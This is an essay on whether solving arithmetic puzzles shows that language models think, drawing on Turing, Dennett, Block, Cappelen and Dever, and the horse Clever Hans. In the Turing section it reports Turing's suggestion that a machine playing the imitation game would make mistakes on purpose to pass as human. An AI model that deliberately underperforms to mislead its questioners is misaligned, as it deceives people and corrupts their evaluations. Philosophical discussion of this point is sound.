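# Arithmetic puzzles as evidence of thinking in AI

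## The question and the words it uses

Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued over whether machines can think since the first mechanical calculators of the seventeenth century. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this an everyday argument. They reply in ordinary language and solve mathematics problems, and people who see the same responses draw opposite conclusions. Arithmetic puzzles are among the simplest ways to examine the disagreement, because each has a definite answer that anyone can check.

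In one invented puzzle, a ◇ b means 3a − b, so 2 ◇ 1 is 5. The task is to find the number x for which x ◇ 1 = 5 ◇ x. The left side is 3x − 1 and the right side is 15 − x, so 4x = 16 and x = 4, which makes both sides 11. The diamond has no standard meaning in school arithmetic, and the order of the numbers matters: 4 ◇ 1 is 11, while 1 ◇ 4 is −1. A solver has to take the rule from the question and apply it twice, with x in a different place each time.

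If a person works alone and answers "4", most people would say that the person thought about the problem. Nobody seriously doubts that a language model can give the same answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that language models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. People disagree about what the correct answer shows. To ascribe thought to something is to judge, on some evidence, that it thinks, and the bar is the evidence a person requires before making that judgement. For some people the diamond puzzle clears the bar or goes some way towards it, while for others no puzzle could.

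### Thinking and its neighbours

"Thinking" has no agreed definition. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, declined to give one in a 1952 radio broadcast quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. He said that, if pressed, he could offer little more than "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". A rough account is enough here. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) describe thinking as having thoughts and moving between them, where thoughts include judgements, beliefs and desires. On the diamond puzzle, that would mean moving from the judgement that the two sides are equal to the judgement that 4x is 16, and then to x = 4. Thinking in this sense is an activity that takes time and can go badly, so a pupil who struggles with the puzzle for a minute and wrongly writes "3" has still thought about it.

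Intelligence is how well a system handles problems, and how many kinds it can handle. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. By that standard even a thermostat has a trace of intelligence, though hardly anyone would say it thinks. Conversely, the pupil who wrote "3" thought a lot but had little success with that problem.

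Understanding is a grasp of how things are connected, and people keep it while they sleep. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three grades of it. At the lowest, a model has a concept, meaning that it connects different appearances of the same thing, as it might with "minus", "less" and "take away". At the next, it keeps track of particular facts about the world and how they change. At the highest, it has replaced memorised facts with a compact principle that connects them. For the diamond, that would mean using the rule 3a − b instead of a stored list of values. People often think hard about things they barely understand, so evidence of thinking is only indirect evidence of understanding, and vice versa.

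The word "consciousness" causes the most trouble. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes its definitions from two philosophers. Thomas Nagel considered a system conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system, which is very hard to establish from outside. Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which a system has when information is available to it for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. Sentience is narrower than either and means experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or suffering. A machine that could use the number 11 in its next step might have a little access consciousness without having any experience.

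Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. This is a reasonable starting assumption, since people sometimes find that a solution comes to them after they have stopped attending to the problem, but some people who believe arithmetic could never show thought reject it. One can ask whether solving the puzzle shows thinking without first deciding whether the machine has conscious experience.

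### Evidence, proof and definition

A correct answer could support the claim "this machine thinks" strongly or weakly, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between stronger and weaker kinds of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets out four readings of the conversation test that Turing proposed in 1950, and all four also apply to the diamond.

On the strongest reading, solving such puzzles is both necessary and sufficient for thinking, and so defines it. But then a four-year-old who knows no algebra does not think, which is absurd. (Turing's own test was not a definition either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* presents success in it as enough for thinking, while allowing that a thinking machine might fail.) On a weaker reading, solving the puzzle is sufficient but not necessary. The answer "4" would then prove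 thought, but something without thought could give it by a lucky guess, which refutes this reading. Weaker still, the answer might be a criterion, which justifies ascribing thought unless some further fact cancels it, such as the discovery that somebody gave the machine the solution. Or the answer might only make it more probable that the machine thinks, by an amount that depends on the circumstances.

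An objection to one of these readings may not affect the others. The fact that a guesser could say "4" defeats the claim that the answer proves thinking, but only slightly weakens the claim that it is evidence of thinking. Someone who picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random will be right one time in ten, but the chance of getting five new puzzles of the same kind all right is one in 100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about conversation, where long, repeated tests with skilled questioners count for much more than one short test.

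Repetition rules out luck, but a program for solving linear equations also gets five out of five, and few people would count its success as thought. Whether a language model's success is evidence of thinking therefore depends on how the model resembles a person working on the puzzle, how it resembles the equation-solving program, and which resemblances matter.

### What kind of machine answers

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token. Some tokens are whole words, and some are fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann describe a system that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". At the end of the diamond puzzle, after "x =", a model might give the token "4" a probability of 0.9 and spread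 the rest over other tokens. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next.

Because a model's choice of output can involve chance, the same model may answer "4" on one run and "3" on another. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with any single sample from it. Lin also explains that training produces a formula, rather than the table of canned replies people often imagine. The formula assigns probabilities to continuations, including continuations of text that nobody has written before.

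The weights begin as random numbers, and a method called gradient descent makes them useful. Developers feed the network passages from a huge collection of text and have it predict each next token. The lower the probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger its error. For every weight, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this process an enormous number of times.

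A toy version needs only one weight, w. The network multiplies its input by w, and the training examples are numbers paired with their triples. For the input 2, the right answer is 6. With w = 1 the network answers 2, and its squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is −16, so a higher w would help. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises w to 1.8, and the squared error drops to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28 and cuts the squared error to about 2.07, and after that w gradually approaches 3. Nobody told the program to triple its input, but the steps that reduce the error move w towards 3.

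In a network with billions of weights, the same training procedure could in principle produce many different methods of getting answers right, and the people who ran the training cannot simply read off which one the network uses. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know every multiplication the network performs but still cannot say in general what method those multiplications carry out.

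After this first stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions, to give replies that human raters prefer and, in many recent systems, to work through problems before answering. They then stop changing the weights, which contain whatever the model has learned about subtraction and equations. If the rule for the diamond was not in the training text, the model can get it only from the question.

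A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. For the diamond, it might read "3x − 1 = 15 − x", "4x = 16", "x = 4". Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use results it has already written down. Writing a chain of thought improves performance on many tasks that involve logic.

The term "chain of thought" suggests more than writing out intermediate steps. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) discusses the paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised the technique. Wei and colleagues defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language. They cautioned that the technique's success "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", yet claimed in their title that it elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues object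 that such words are used in a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday sense at the same time. Some systems now have a setting with "thinking" in its name that makes the model write more before it answers, but the name is no evidence about whether the model thinks.

A model that runs a calculator or a piece of code is a different case from one that answers alone. Many chat products surround the model with software that lets it call other programs. Given the diamond puzzle, the model might write a few lines of code that try every whole number from −100 to 100. An ordinary interpreter then runs the code and returns the result as text, which the model passes on. The model translates the puzzle into code, but the multiplying, subtracting and comparing all happen outside the network. The translation may be good evidence of something, but it doesn't show that the model can work out the answer.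 Lin therefore asks anyone who describes a model's abilities to specify the tools and the surrounding software.

Gottlieb and colleagues raise a related difficulty about parts and wholes. The early visual system makes inferences, yet nobody thinks that a person makes inferences in order to see. Similarly, a calculation somewhere inside a system doesn't necessarily mean that the system as a whole has thought it through. People disagree most about cases in which the model has no outside help, whether or not it writes a chain of thought.

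### Why arithmetic became the test case

Arithmetic was among the first kinds of mental work that machines took over. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal, a young French mathematician, built a machine that could add and subtract. In *Pensées*, the notes he left unfinished at his death, he wrote that the machine's results come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it does nothing that would let us credit it with will, as we do animals. This was a large concession, since he also wrote in the notes that all human dignity lies in thought. He was also distinguishing getting results from wanting something, which normally go together in people.

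The question arose again two centuries later with the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed in England but never completed. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of it in 1842 after Babbage had lectured in Turin. His *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* divided mathematical labour into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. Menabrea assigned only the mechanical part to the machine. He wrote that it was "not a thinking being" but an automaton.

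Menabrea also described a case in which people did the mechanical part. The French government had ordered enormous mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony, who was in charge, left the last stage to about eighty workers, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract. Others had already chosen the formulas and computed the key values. The workers could all think, but their correct sums were weak evidence of it.

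Ada Lovelace translated Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine into English in 1843 and added her own notes, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to instruct it to do. She introduced this remark with a warning against overrating a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, undervaluing it. She also thought the Engine could do more than repeat old results. It could solve a formula that nobody had worked out beforehand, provided that somebody knew the series of operations to go through.

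By Lovelace's account, a new answer does not show that a machine has originated anything. With the right punched cards, the Engine would have found x = 4 for a puzzle nobody had set before, and the credit would have belonged to whoever knew the steps. Credit is harder to assign with language models, because no programmer wrote out the steps for the diamond. Gradient descent adjusted the network's weights on human-written text, much of which contains worked equations, and the resulting network can solve the puzzle.

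People draw three different conclusions from that. On the performance view, solving the right problems is itself good evidence of thought. On the process view, a correct answer shows thought only if the machine produced it in the right way. On the denial view, no arithmetic result could show thought, because thought needs something that such results do not reveal.

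## The view that performance is the evidence

The best-known statement of the performance view is Alan Turing's, although he asked far more of a machine than arithmetic. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that if the ordinary use of the words decided the matter, a Gallup poll could answer the question. He thought this absurd, so he almost immediately replaced the question with one about a game.

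### Turing's game

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a game. In the game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing hides voices and appearances, so the machine isn't at a disadvantage for lacking a human body. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

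In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for 34957 + 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds gives Turing's figure. He did not comment on the mistake there, but later in the paper he considered the objection that an interrogator could expose the machine by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

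Accurate arithmetic, then, would reveal that the player was a machine. Computers could already do long multiplications in 1950, and Turing did not offer this as a reason to say that they thought. He was more interested in range, and the player who adds also has to find a checkmate and talk about poetry. Someone who treats arithmetic puzzles as evidence of thought goes further than Turing did, and needs puzzles that require more than following a procedure supplied in advance. The diamond puzzle is a modest example, since the solver has to get the rule from the question.

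Turing also answered the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same applies to other people. Rather than argue about it forever, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

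He then described the viva voce, an oral examination that people already use to find out whether someone understands a subject or has merely "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet why "a summer's day" could not be "a spring day". The author answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

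In a viva on the diamond puzzle, the examiner might follow the answer "4" by changing the rule to 3a + b and asking for the new x. The left side is now 3x + 1 and the right side is 15 + x, so x is 7. If asked why 4 no longer works, the solver can point out that it makes the left side 13 and the right side 19. A pupil who had learned "4" by heart would be stuck as soon as the rule changed.

Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, later said that the paper was meant less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". Jack Copeland quotes the remark in an introduction to Turing's text. The paper leaves much of its argument for others to fill in.

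### The parity argument

The parity argument turns Turing's polite convention into a demand for consistency. It goes in steps:

1. A new pupil solves the diamond puzzle, and her teacher judges that she thought about it.
2. The teacher went by what she wrote and said. He did not examine her brain, and would not have known what to look for.
3. So he accepts that solving a new puzzle can be good evidence of thought, even when nobody has inspected the mechanism.
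4. A language model solves the same puzzle and copes with the same follow-up questions.
5. Evidence that counts in one case counts in the other, unless the cases differ in some way that bears on thinking.
6. Anyone who credits the pupil and refuses the model therefore owes an account of that difference.

The conclusion is that anyone who refuses to count a model's correct answers as evidence of thinking must give a reason. It leaves open whether the model thinks and whether a good reason for refusing exists. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) imagine a man called Adam who asks the model Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the right answer. Adam takes correct answers from people as a sign that they know things, but won't do so with Claude. Unless he can say why he treats Claude differently, they write, this "looks like special pleading".

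Many arguments that models don't think simply describe the machine and add the word "just". Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that people who call models "just next-token predictors" rarely specify which capacity the models are supposed to lack. Cappelen and Dever compare this to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player from the fact that he is a basketball player. Models do predict tokens, but that doesn't settle whether they also think.

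In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro proposes seven tests for prejudice about minds. One is a demand for consistency: "Would you apply this standard to humans?" He does not treat one failure as decisive. A double standard can be justified in a particular case, and he becomes suspicious only when someone uses such moves wholesale. That seems right, so the parity argument can be answered.

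This view is easily answered for a pocket calculator, which matches the pupil on sums but cannot take a rule from a sentence or say why 4 stopped working. Models are harder to dismiss in this way because they do so much else. *Language and Thought* (2025) says that large language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across domains. The paper means that they regularly make reasonably good inferences about such things as language, causation, logic and mathematics, and do so by more than memorisation. It adds that even a model that repeats a passage from its training data has solved a hard inference problem in choosing the passage. This last claim is too generous, because a search engine also picks out fitting passages and few people think it has reasoned about their contents.

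### Dennett's intentional stance

The parity argument doesn't explain why behaviour should be a good guide to minds. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an explanation in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, one might predict that a chess computer won't take its opponent's knight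 because it knows that it would lose a rook and doesn't want to.

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Predicting a language model's answer to the diamond puzzle from the physical stance would mean working through billions of weights, but from the intentional stance it takes a few seconds. We assume that the model wants to solve the equation and believes that a ◇ b means 3a − b, and we predict that it will answer 4, or 7 if somebody changes the minus to a plus.

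This test looks too easy to pass, and Dennett raised the difficulty himself. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone could already predict that, so attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power. Dennett did allow thermostats a handful of beliefs with very little content. He saw no point between a thermostat and a person at which real belief begins, only a very large difference of degree.

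Another worry is that, on this view, a system counts as having beliefs only because the observer doesn't know enough to predict it from physics. Dennett replied by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They foresee how a stockbroker's finger will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. If they don't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, a model can give the same answer as "4", "x = 4" or "quatre". Someone who could calculate each token from the weights, but did not see that these were the same answer, would also miss a real pattern.

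Dennett thought that a system's versatility limits what could be going on inside it. Puzzles of the same form as the diamond one have a rule that multiplies a and b by whole numbers, and an equation with two more whole numbers. If all four range from 1 to 99, there are 99⁴ such puzzles, or about 96 million, and every further number multiplies the total by 99. A stored list of answers soon becomes impossibly large. Dennett argued that the brain, which is finite and compact, must avoid this kind of explosion by using some economical principle that it can extend indefinitely. For the same reason, defenders of the performance view have less reason to worry about Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up every reply in a giant table. But Dennett also warned against expecting the brain to contain a separate part for each belief. The pattern in behaviour is real whether or not a similar pattern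 exists inside.

His account gives more support for ascribing beliefs to a model than for saying that it thinks. If thinking is a movement from one thought to another, it matters whether the model passed through 4x = 16 on its way to x = 4, but the intentional stance predicts the answer "4" whether or not it did.

### From correct answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with what any user might report, that the model understands questions and answers them. They then claim that some mental capacities imply others. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Something that can choose answers to suit questions,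 and actions to suit goals, can reason. On this argument, a model that keeps solving new diamond puzzles knows some algebra, has beliefs about x and reasons its way to them.

Cappelen and Dever offer the links as evidence and take no position on what beliefs or intentions are. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, it is reasonable to conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Stories about imaginary machines that behave like people but have no minds show only that behaviour could mislead us, which we already knew. To weaken the case, a sceptic would have to find a particular feature that such machines lack, show that minds need it, and show that language models lack it too. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar makes the bolder claim that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough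 for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever structure lies underneath. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book.

They also don't require perfection. An eight-year-old makes things up, contradicts herself and wanders off in the middle of a question, but nobody concludes that she has no beliefs. A person who adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975 has dropped a carry, as in Turing's example, but can evidently add.

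The argument depends almost entirely on its opening observation. Someone who doubts that a model thinks will also doubt that it understands the question, and will describe what happened differently. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extraordinarily good at telling what has a mind, with a success rate they would put "well over 99%". We find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for a theory of what a language is. They also point out that people take back the claim that a refrigerator is angry when challenged, but stand by what they say about chatbots. Someone who says that ChatGPT found the error in a program, for example, goes on to explain which line it was on.

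This shows that people are not joking, but it doesn't settle how much they mean. LaCroix and colleagues' complaint about "reasoning" applies here too, because a programmer can insist that ChatGPT really found the error and mean only that it printed the right line number. The later steps in the argument also have gaps. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever never explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, if it has any. For the diamond puzzle, it is much easier to accept that correct answers show knowledge of algebra than that answering shows a desire to tell somebody something.

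### Whether the pupil's answer counts because she is human

Anyone who rejects the parity argument has to name a relevant difference between the pupil and the model, and the obvious one is that the pupil is built like us. When her teacher reads "4" on her paper, he already knows that she has a human brain and that she learned arithmetic over several years. He also knows from his own experience that people usually solve such puzzles by thinking about them, so he can infer from her answer that she probably did too. He has no such background knowledge about a network trained by gradient descent on a huge collection of text.

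Cappelen and Dever see that this threatens their claim that humans are skilled at detecting minds. Perhaps we are only good at recognising people, who happen to have minds. Our record would then not be evidence that we can detect minds in unfamiliar forms. They answer that readers and film-goers readily credit minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. If aliens stepped out of a spaceship, asked questions in English and told jokes, hardly anyone would insist on dissecting them before agreeing that they understood English.

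But fiction shows what people are willing to believe, and they might be wrong. The 99 per cent figure has a similar weakness. It rests on people, dogs and refrigerators, about which everybody already agrees, and we have no independent way to check our judgement in disputed cases.

Evidence from animals is a better reply. Gilestro points out that scientists consider octopuses intelligent because they solve new problems, and crows because of how they reason about causes. Bees have only about a million neurons. In an experiment Gilestro describes, Loukola and colleagues (2017) let bumblebees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the observers tried the task without the demonstrator, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen it move. They had learned the goal and were not simply copying the movement. Gilestro studies insect cognition and declares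 a professional stake in the matter, but the finding does show that we can learn about creatures with brains very unlike ours from their behaviour.

Unlike a language model, though, a bee did not learn from an enormous written record of people solving problems. So when a model answers like a person, its answer may echo thinking that people did before it, rather than show thinking of its own. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate divided along these lines, in which some people credit the models' success to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. The pupil also learned from other people's worked examples, but from far fewer.

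So the parity argument is only partly answered. It is reasonable to give a model more puzzles, stranger rules and a longer oral exam than a child would get, but not to ignore the results. Gilestro's own Bayesian version of Turing's game allows for both points because it combines performance with evidence about the mechanism.

### Who does the inferring

Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the visual system makes inferences that the person does not, and this remains a difficulty even if the model passes every viva. The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many scenes, and the visual system has to settle on one. Cappelen and Dever mention an example, though for another purpose. People who look into the hollow side of a mask see a face that bulges towards them, because the visual system assumes that objects are probably convex. The viewer never considered that assumption, and she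 usually still sees the bulge after learning that the mask is hollow. Philosophers call such inference sub-personal, meaning that a part of the person does it rather than the person herself.

Some process in a network might likewise get from the rule for the diamond to the number 4 without the model as a whole thinking. This threatens the fifth step of the parity argument, because the model could match the pupil's answers while only the pupil had reasoned, and the same evidence would then not count equally in both cases. It also breaks Cappelen and Dever's link between choosing answers and reasoning.

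A defender of the performance view can reply that the two cases differ in what the system can do with the premises. The viewer cannot state her visual system's assumption about convex objects, give it up or use it to work out anything else. A model can state the rule for the diamond, follow a changed rule and use the value of x in another problem. Dennett's comparison of simple and versatile systems supports this distinction. A thermostat's states serve one function, whereas in a richer system the same state can serve as a premise for many conclusions. On this reply, a long and varied viva does much more to rule out sub-personal inference than the bare answer "4", which does little.

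Some evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, discusses work by Gurnee and colleagues on an internal workspace in Claude models. Routine tracking of syntax and associations happens locally, she reports, while complex, multi-step problems pass through the shared workspace, whose contents influence what the model does next. If so, the solving is not isolated in one part of the network, unlike the visual system's assumption about convex objects. But anyone who relies on this finding is no longer judging by performance alone.

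Gottlieb and colleagues propose a different behavioural test, of whether reasons can change how a thinker moves from one thought to the next. Someone who was once sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel queasy at its smell after learning that poison on the fish was to blame, because the association does not respond to that reason. They argue that further training changes a model much as conditioning changes an animal, and that correcting a model in conversation does not really give it reasons either. They conclude that models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

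The viva on the diamond puzzle counts against this to some extent. When the examiner changes one sign in the rule, the answer changes from 4 to 7, as the algebra requires. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the new rule is a new stimulus, and that the model has not revised anything in response to a reason. Even if they are right, this weakens the performance view less than it seems to, because they count association as a kind of thinking. For example, someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" and thinks of lawyers is thinking, however little reasoning is involved.

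## The view that the way the answer is produced decides

On the process view, what the answer x = 4 shows about a model depends on whether the model reached it by reasoning or by association. Everyday judgements often follow the same principle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a student who finds a test's answer key on the internet and copies from it without understanding. Her answers may be perfect, but they are poor evidence of intelligence.

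Ned Block gives an example from chess in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way to the end, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone watching only one board would think Jones brilliant. The moves are just as good once the trick is known, but they are no longer evidence of how well Jones plays.

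### Block's lookup machine

Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else, so his argument bears directly on whether something thinks. He argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

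Block's counterexample is an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is vast but finite. Block supposes that a large team with a huge grant goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent character, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

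When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it and prints the second sentence of one picked at random. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine would pass Turing's oral examination on the sonnet, including the follow-up questions, but it only ever matches and copies. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to whoever on the team thought of it.

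Block thinks a machine can deserve credit for what it does even though people designed it. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not her parents'. This matters for language models, because nobody wrote out their answers in advance. For Block, the lookup machine's real defect is that its processing is of the most elementary sort, not that it has authors. He thinks an identical machine that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent.

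Under this argument, something can think without working as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, make films we enjoy and write for our journals, but whose psychology works on very different principles from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process disqualifies a system from being intelligent. A process theorist can therefore credit a language model with thought while accepting that it works nothing like a pupil.

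### A stored table of sums

Someone could build part of Block's machine for arithmetic. Suppose a ◇ b means pa − qb, and the task is to find x such that x ◇ m = n ◇ x. Then px − qm = pn − qx, so (p + q)x = pn + qm, and x = (pn + qm)/(p + q). In the original puzzle, p is 3, q and m are 1, and n is 5, so x = 16/4 = 4.

One program could work out this formula each time. Another could just store a table of the answers to all 96 million puzzles in which the four numbers run from 1 to 99. Given 3, 1, 1 and 5, it would look up the matching row and print "4". At ten bytes an answer, the table would take up slightly less than a gigabyte, small enough to fit on a phone. Within that range the two programs give the same answer to every puzzle, but only the first multiplies or adds the numbers in the question. Few people would say that either program thinks, but it is natural to say that only the first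 solves the puzzles. That judgement can't be based on the answers.

The obvious reply is to ask about numbers outside the table's range. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that no finite table could cover open-ended arithmetic, because an interrogator can name any pair of numbers and the table would need infinitely many entries. A finite system that could answer every such question would therefore need a method for cases that nobody had listed.

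Choi turns this into a definition. A system memorises if its description has to grow as it produces more independent outputs, and it knows a domain if its description can stay the same size while the number of outputs grows without limit. By this standard, a program for long addition knows addition, but a table of sums does not, and neither does a circuit that adds numbers up to a fixed length, because longer numbers need more components. The definition captures something important about tables, but its result for the circuit is strange, because the circuit carries digits correctly, and many process theorists would classify it differently.

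Block had considered the objection about size. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. A single conceivable exception refutes the claim that intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, whether or not anyone could build it. The machine could not pass a test of unlimited length, but no human being could either, because human lives are finite.

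Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in 1978, in response to an early version of the paper. His amended account defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching required. Block replied that this concedes his point, because how much a system searches is a fact about its internal process. This seems right, and it also applies to Dennett's argument from versatility. Versatile performance is impressive largely because it rules out a lookup table, so people are using performance as evidence about the process.

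Block doubted that efficiency would be enough. He imagined a robot whose computer contains a complete description of your psychology. When somebody asks it a question, it deduces what you would say and says it. This need not involve a combinatorial explosion in the search, yet Block suggested that the robot might simulate your thinking without thinking your thoughts. He admitted that he had not fully argued for this. The robot closely resembles a language model, which learns by predicting what people write, though no one gives the model a theory of human psychology.

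*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues against him that his machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its processes. This is hard to apply to the two diamond programs, which give identical answers throughout the table's range. Their behaviour differs only outside that range, where the table has no answers.

Block's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who defines thinking as a kind of performance or says that performance guarantees thought. It is much weaker against someone who, like Cappelen and Dever, treats correct answers as evidence, because nobody could build a complete table of answers for a varied enough test. But there are other ways to get right answers without working them out.

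### The horse that seemed to calculate

In 1904 a horse called Hans was answering arithmetic questions in a Berlin courtyard. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the free daily performances. Hans replied by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, to give 9/10. Asked what number leaves 3 when 9 is taken away, he tapped twelve times. For the factors of 28 he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He tapped faster when the number was large.

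Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who spent four years teaching him much as a schoolteacher would, with wooden pins and a counting frame. When Hans solved problems they had never practised, von Osten took this as proof that the horse understood what numbers mean and had not just memorised how many times to tap. People reason the same way when a language model solves a puzzle it has never seen.

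Some sceptics attributed Hans's performance to an extraordinary memory, and others to fraud. But Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched closely and found no tricks. They also thought they could rule out unintentional signals of any familiar kind.

Pfungst, who worked at the Psychological Institute in Berlin, then ran experiments with its director, Carl Stumpf. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series he showed Hans cards with numerals, sometimes held so that only Hans could see them. In another, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum with both numbers known. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the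 failures on a tired or sulky horse.

Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or out of sight. In 11 of the 102 trials, Hans struggled so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst could not classify the trial. Hans answered 18 per cent of these correctly. The table gives the other results.

| Task and condition | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals, questioner knew the number | 42 | 98% |
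| Numerals, nobody knew the number | 49 | 8% |
| Sums, questioners knew the total | 31 | 94% |
| Sums, nobody knew the total | 31 | 10% |
| Blinders, questioner in view | 56 | 89% |
| Blinders, questioner out of sight | 35 | 6% |

Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst worked out why by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it.

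Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got fourteen. If he stooped to write a note, Hans began to tap without being asked a question. Hans tapped faster for large numbers because von Osten bent further forward when he expected a long answer, and the further a questioner bent, the faster Hans tapped.

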